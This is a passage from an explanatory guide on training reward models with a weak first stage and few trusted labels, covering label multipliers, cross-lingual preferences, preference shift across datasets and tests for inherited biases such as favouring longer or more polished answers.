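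A developer can use about 100 local labels to tell whether a reward model handles a language poorly or applies a different standard from its speakers. Local speakers write prompts on subjects that matter to them, choose the better of two responses to each, and translate the prompts and responses into English. The reward model then scores both versions. If its choices match the speakers' in English but not in the local language, it handles the language poorly, and more unlabelled text may help. If it makes the same choice in both versions and the speakers disagree, the speakers probably have a different standard, which the model can learn only from local labels.

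As in the pilot test, a second speaker should judge some of the same pairs, because some disagreement is normal. In the data Wu and colleagues used for summaries, two people agreed only 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish.

### What has to be similar

Similar grammar was a poor guide to which languages worked well together. None of the 123 linguistic features that Wu and colleagues checked reliably predicted successful transfer. When they used reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on Vietnamese improved English summaries the most.

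The type of text mattered more, at least for preparing the policy. When Wu and colleagues replaced the policy's original examples with translations from another language, its summaries became much worse, partly because the examples came from different sources, such as news in one language and how-to articles in another. Most of the loss disappeared when they instead translated the original examples into the other language and back, which kept the subject matter but added translation errors.

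For robots, too, the pretraining data has to cover the judgements that the new task requires. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained a reward model on a simulated cheetah running at ten speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 metres per second. The model then learned a target speed within that range, 1.5 metres per second, from only about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE performed far worse even with 1,000. When Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues left their artificial failures out of the training data, the smaller RoboReward model remained just as accurate on the type of robot for which the data included real failures, but its average error across the whole test set rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

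Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the pretraining tasks, but they didn't test how different it has to be. A developer can find out which works better for a particular task by comparing the pretrained reward model with one trained from scratch, as with any other first stage.

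## Measuring the labels saved and the errors inherited

Developers can train the same model with and without a first stage and plot a learning curve for each, showing quality against the number of trusted labels. The horizontal distance between the curves shows how many labels the first stage saves. Developers need separate tests to find the errors the first stage leaves behind, because a reward model can learn from few labels and still favour long answers.

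### The label multiplier

The label multiplier compares how many trusted labels the two curves need to reach the same score:

label multiplier = labels needed without the first stage / labels needed with it

If 1,000 labels after pretraining give 70% accuracy, and it takes 4,000 labels to reach 70% without pretraining, the multiplier is 4.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used this kind of measure for models that learned to predict Python code. They compared models trained only on Python with models pretrained on ordinary text. For a model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was worth about 1,000 times that much additional Python. When Python was scarce, this formula fitted their results:

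extra data = k × (fine-tuning data)^0.18 × (parameters)^0.38

where k is a constant. Ten times as much fine-tuning data makes the extra data only about 1.5 times larger, so the multiplier falls. This table applies the exponent of 0.18 to the example above. The numbers are only an illustration, because the exponent comes from code and not from preferences.

| Trusted labels after the first stage | Labels needed without it | Labels saved | Multiplier |
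|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,080 | 1,980 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 14,500 | 4,500 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 107,000 | 6,900 | 1.07 |

A paper could accurately report any of these multipliers for the same first stage. The number of labels saved is more useful for a budget. At $20 per label, saving 3,000 labels saves $60,000, which a developer can compare with the cost of the first stage.

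The multiplier can also fall below 1. Hernandez and colleagues' smallest models did better without pretraining when trained on more than 100 million characters of Python. They call this ossification and suggest that pretraining leaves the model less able to adapt, though they didn't test whether better training settings would help.

A multiplier measured on one task may not hold on another. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) fitted a similar law with a "transfer gap", which is small when pretraining on one kind of data works well for another. The gap varied a lot between datasets. When it is large, buying good fine-tuning data is the more cost-effective choice.

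Small errors in measuring accuracy can cause large errors in the multiplier. If accuracy rises by two points with each doubling of the labels, an error of one point changes the multiplier by a factor of 1.4. If the measured multiplier is 4, the true one could be anywhere from 2.8 to 5.7.

Testing at too few label counts causes a similar problem. In GRAM's summarization experiments, 5,000 labels gave 74.7% accuracy after the best first stage. Without a first stage, 5,000 labels gave 56.5% and 92,000 gave 77.8%. Reaching 74.7% without a first stage would therefore take between 5,000 and 92,000 labels, which puts the multiplier between 1 and 18. A straight line between the two points on a logarithmic scale gives about 12, but learning curves usually bend. Runs at 20,000 and 50,000 labels would be needed to narrow the range.

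### What a fair test needs

Both curves should use the same base model and the same source of trusted labels. Otherwise, a difference in label quality can look like a benefit of pretraining. Five label counts, doubling from 500 to 8,000, would usually show the shape of the curves. Each count needs at least three runs, each with a new sample of labels, because one set of 500 may be more useful than another.

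Labels used to choose settings or decide when to stop training also count. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied methods that train text classifiers on noisy labels from sources such as keyword rules. These methods supposedly needed no clean training labels, but they used clean validation labels to choose the best version of the model. Without those, none of the methods did noticeably better than the noisy labels themselves. Training directly on the clean validation labels beat the methods in almost every case, and on most datasets just over ten labels per class were enough.

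The same paper gives some support to training in two stages. When Zhu and colleagues continued training on the clean labels after every method, the sophisticated methods barely beat plain fine-tuning on noisy labels and then clean ones.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that the older datasets were too easy. They looked for the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on those alone catches up with methods that also use noisy labels, so the multiplier falls to 1. It was below 200 labels on four of six older datasets, but above 1,000 on two harder ones, one of product reviews in 31 categories and the other of banking questions in 77. On a third harder dataset, which covers unfair contract terms, training on clean labels alone had not caught up even with all 200 available labels.

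The two papers' findings conflict less than you would expect from their titles. A thousand labels spread over 77 categories is only about 13 per category, close to the number that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient. Zhang and colleagues also didn't count the labelled examples that people studied when writing the keyword rules, which numbered 250 for the product reviews. Both papers used small classifiers, so their exact crossover points don't apply to reward models.

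Counting validation labels changes the multiplier a lot when the label budget is small. If both sides of the earlier comparison each use another 500 labels to choose the best version of the model, the multiplier falls from 4 to 4,500/1,500, or 3.

The model with the first stage has also had more training than the baseline without it. A fair comparison should give the baseline the same amount of extra training on the same texts, with the votes shuffled at random. If the baseline improves just as much, the benefit came from the texts and not the votes. The developer should also tune both models equally thoroughly, since a poorly tuned baseline can make the first stage look more useful than it is. If the developer has to pay for the first stage, another fair comparison is a larger model trained for the same total cost.

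Finally, the test should include training a policy with each reward model and having the trusted judges compare the results, because accuracy alone can miss a benefit to the policy, as it did with POLAR. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) applies the same principle to buying labels. It chooses pairs by how much they are expected to improve the final policy, and these may not be the pairs that give the most accurate estimate of preferences overall.

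### Published savings side by side

| Study | First stage | Trusted labels | Who gave them | What was measured | Saving or gain claimed | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Votes and reverted edits | 500 or 5,000 pairs | Seven existing datasets | Reward model accuracy | Higher accuracy in large models, no multiplier | No |
| Wang and colleagues, *WorldPM* | 15 million forum votes | 7,000 to 800,000 pairs | Trained annotators, GPT-4 or public datasets | Reward model accuracy, best of 64 responses | 0.3 to 3.3 points on average | Yes, with an unstated number of private labels |
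| *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* | Recognising which model wrote a text | 150,000 rankings | Annotators | Reward model accuracy, policy benchmarks | 2.4 points for a policy trained with the larger reward model | Yes |
| Wang, Gan and colleagues, GRAM | Writing pairs of responses | 5,000 pairs | Existing summary dataset | Reward model accuracy | 11 to 18 points | Not with 5,000 labels |
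| Mallen and Belrose | A small model's answers | Up to about 4,100 | Known correct answers | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | Depends on budget | No |
| Xu and colleagues, *RLTHF* | GPT-4o's labels | About 6,500 or 9,700 | Existing human labels, some reversed by a reward model | Label accuracy, policy win rate | 6 to 7% of the labels | No, DPO |
| Afzali and colleagues | A small model's labels | About 14,000 | Existing human labels | Policy win rate, by a reward model | 20% of the labels | No, DPO and variants |
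| Lee, Lim and colleagues | Unpaired responses, used alongside the labels | 611 pairs | GPT-4 | Policy win rate, by a GPT-4 model | Beat a rival with ten times as many pairs on one of two models | No, direct preference tuning |
| Ye and Benton | None | About 7,500 grades | A Claude model | Policy score, by the same model | 20 times fewer for 80% of the gap | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | None | Under 20,000 choices | A simulated human | Policy quality | 10 times fewer | Yes |
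| Hejna and Sadigh | 1.5 million comparisons on other tasks | 200 to 2,500 comparisons | A program | Robot's success rate | 20 times fewer | Yes |

The claims "6% of labels", "20 times fewer" and "8 points more accurate" sound comparable, but they measure different things.

The 6% is a share of an existing dataset whose size is partly accidental. Six percent of 161,000 comparisons is about 9,700, which is a 17-fold saving only if training on human labels alone requires all 161,000. If 30,000 human labels would do just as well, the saving is about threefold. Xu and colleagues' results don't include the learning curve that would show how many human labels are needed.

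The "20 times fewer" figure from Hejna and Sadigh's simulated robot tasks is a ratio between two budgets. It comes closer to a label multiplier, but they ran the method without pretraining at only two budgets, the full one from earlier work and one twentieth of it. That method might have succeeded with half the full budget, which would reduce the saving to tenfold. The saving could also exceed twentyfold, because on three of the six tasks the pretrained reward model did nearly as well with half its usual number of comparisons.

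A claim such as "8 points more accurate" compares scores at a fixed number of labels. The number of labels saved depends on how much accuracy rises as labels are added. *WorldPM*, for example, reports an 8.4-point gain on reasoning questions for its smaller model after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2. If each doubling of the labels adds two points, this gain is worth 18 times as many labels, but if each doubling adds four points, it is worth only about four times as many. The share of errors removed depends on the starting accuracy, so going from 88.0% to 96.4% removes 70% of the errors, while a similar gain from 60.8% to 69.3% removes 22%. The 8.4-point gain was also more than three times that model's average gain.

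No published language-model study seems to vary both the first stage and the number of trusted labels, then measure the effect on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Hejna and Sadigh's study comes closest. It has five runs per setting and measures the policy's performance, but it uses simulated robots, and a program gives most of the labels.

The missing study would be expensive but possible. Two starting points, five label counts and three runs of each would require 30 reward models and 30 policies. At $20 per label, a shared pool of 8,000 expert labels would cost $160,000, though all three runs at the highest count would then use the same labels. A strong model could provide the labels instead to reduce the cost, and people could check the final policies with a smaller set of comparisons.

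### How preference shift affects a reward model

Even a carefully measured multiplier applies only to the preferences used in the test. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied what happens to a reward model when those preferences change. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, they:

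1. Trained a small teacher on half of the original training labels.
2. Had the teacher label the other half.
3. Trained a larger student on the teacher's labels.
4. Tested the student on new pairs from the same dataset and from the other two in its category.

In one version, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model taught an 8-billion-parameter one. In the other, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model taught an 8-billion-parameter one. For comparison, Le and colleagues also trained the larger models directly on the original labels. They ran every experiment three times.

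The table gives the Llama models' accuracies on helpfulness. In each cell, the first number is for the student trained in the ordinary way on the teacher's labels, and the second is for the same large model trained on the original labels.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% / 79.3% | 54.4% / 61.0% | 68.7% / 73.5% |
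| Anthropic Helpful | 68.9% / 67.8% | 72.6% / 72.6% | 70.5% / 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.3% / 71.3% | 62.7% / 64.7% | 76.7% / 77.3% |

The student trained on HelpSteer3 chose correctly 75.7% of the time on that dataset but did little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. A large model trained on Anthropic Helpful's original labels reached 72.6% there, so the student fell short by 18.2 points. Le and colleagues divide such a gap into two parts, with every accuracy measured on the target dataset:

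- *Preference shift* is the accuracy of the large model trained on the target's original labels, minus that of the large model trained on the source's original labels. Here it is 72.6 − 61.0, or 11.6 points.
- *Weak supervision* is the accuracy of the large model trained on the source's original labels, minus the student's. Here it is 61.0 − 54.4, or 6.6 points.

Preference shift did far more damage on average. The next table gives the gaps in percentage points across both model families and all six datasets.

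| Training method | Gap on the same dataset | Gap on other datasets | Part from shift | Part from weak supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the teacher's labels | 1.01 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Extra reward for confident predictions | 1.56 | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

With ordinary training, shift accounted for 82% of the loss on other datasets. A developer who tested only on the original dataset would have seen a one-point loss and missed the larger loss caused by shift.

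Calculated from the accuracies in the paper, shift lowered accuracy by an average of 8.4 points on helpfulness but only 2.0 on harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is low partly because some models scored higher on PKU-SafeRLHF after training on a different dataset than after training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The large Llama model scored 96.5% there after training on RAIL, but only 89.3% after training on PKU-SafeRLHF. Models trained on Anthropic Harmless also beat those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. In these cases, the measured loss from shift was negative. Leaving out the four such comparisons raises the overall average loss from 5.2 to 7.4 points.

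ANCHOR is Le and colleagues' own method. It keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before training and penalises the student for moving away from it:

total loss = preference loss + λ × average squared difference between the two models' internal representations of the responses

With λ at 0.0001, this took about 14% more training time in one representative run. It nearly eliminated the loss from weak supervision, but no method of training on the source can be expected to teach preferences that appear only in the target. For example, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its small teacher's 59.4%. Even the large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored only 58.4% there, so better source labels wouldn't have solved the problem.

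SEAM has the large model write reasons based on a list of principles and the small model choose the label. It sometimes did well on other datasets, but its performance on its own dataset often dropped sharply.

*Performance gap recovered* can also be misleading when the gap is small. In the PKU-SafeRLHF experiments, the small Qwen teacher scored 87.97% and the large model trained on original labels scored 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points. A student that scored 1.23 points above the teacher therefore "recovered" more than 1,500% of the gap.

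Le and colleagues can't say which differences between the datasets caused the loss. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens, compared with 56 for Anthropic Helpful, and its prompts are more than three times as long. The datasets' annotators also followed different rules, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4.

The experiments did not include policy training, but they did test how often the Llama reward models chose the best of four responses from UltraFeedback. With ordinary training, the student chose the best response 53.6% of the time after learning from UltraFeedback, 45.2% after learning from HelpSteer3 and 44.2% after learning from Anthropic Helpful. ANCHOR raised these figures by 1 to 4 percentage points.

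In two-stage training, the trusted labels have to make up for this shift as well as for errors in the weak signal. How many labels that takes is still unknown, because Le and colleagues didn't train these students on any labels from the target dataset.

### Tests for inherited errors

To find errors that come from the weak signal, a developer can fine-tune two reward models on the same trusted labels, after pretraining only one of them on the weak signal. An error that only the pretrained model makes probably comes from the weak signal, while an error that both make probably comes from the trusted labels or the base model.

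The simplest test for reliance on length uses trusted pairs whose responses differ in length by less than 10%, where length gives a reward model almost no help. If the first stage improves accuracy by five points on all pairs but by only one point on these matched pairs, most of the improvement probably came from length. Another check is to count how often each reward model chooses the longer response. In the earlier pilot example, the experts chose it in 180 of 300 pairs, or 60%, while the reward model chose it in 216, or 72%.

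A more direct test is to pad good answers with sentences that add nothing and see whether their scores rise. This requires no preference labels, but a person should check that the padding adds nothing. Matching on length can't reveal a preference for headings or a confident tone, so the developer should also test those by changing one feature at a time.

If the weak signal is forum votes, the developer can also test whether the reward model still agrees with the voters when experts don't. Suppose experts judge 300 forum pairs that no model has trained on and disagree with the voters on 90 of them. The reward model trained without the first stage agrees with the voters on 27 of these 90 pairs, and the pretrained one agrees on 45. The difference is 20 percentage points, nearly three times its standard error, so fine-tuning on the trusted labels hasn't fully removed the influence of the votes.

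Preferences from a group that contributed neither votes nor trusted labels show whether the reward model has learned something that people broadly share. Accuracy may drop because the new group wants something else, so a drop isn't necessarily an error. If accuracy drops by the same amount for the reward models with and without pretraining, the trusted labels probably reflect a narrower taste. If it drops much further for the pretrained one, the voters' taste is a more likely cause. The new group's consistency matters too, because careless labels would lower both models' accuracy.

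To test for a bias toward polish, a developer can pair a plain, correct answer with a well-written one that contains a serious mistake. OffsetBias, described earlier, is a public set of such pairs. For a specialised field, a model can rewrite an approved answer in a more impressive style and insert one error, such as a wrong dose. An expert then only has to confirm that the error is real and serious, which is usually quicker than comparing two long answers. The developer should use the raw score for this test, without adjusting for style.

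After reinforcement learning, a judge unrelated to the labeller should compare the two policies. Suppose a model from the labeller's family prefers the policy with the first stage on 62% of 400 prompts, but a judge from another family, trained on different human labels, prefers it on only 54%. The eight-point difference is more than twice its standard error, so part of the policy's apparent lead may come from a writing style that the labeller's family rates highly.

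Even unrelated judges can share errors, so people who don't know which policy produced each response should make the final comparison. A hundred comparisons are enough to detect a large decline in quality, but reliably measuring a five-point difference would take about 400.
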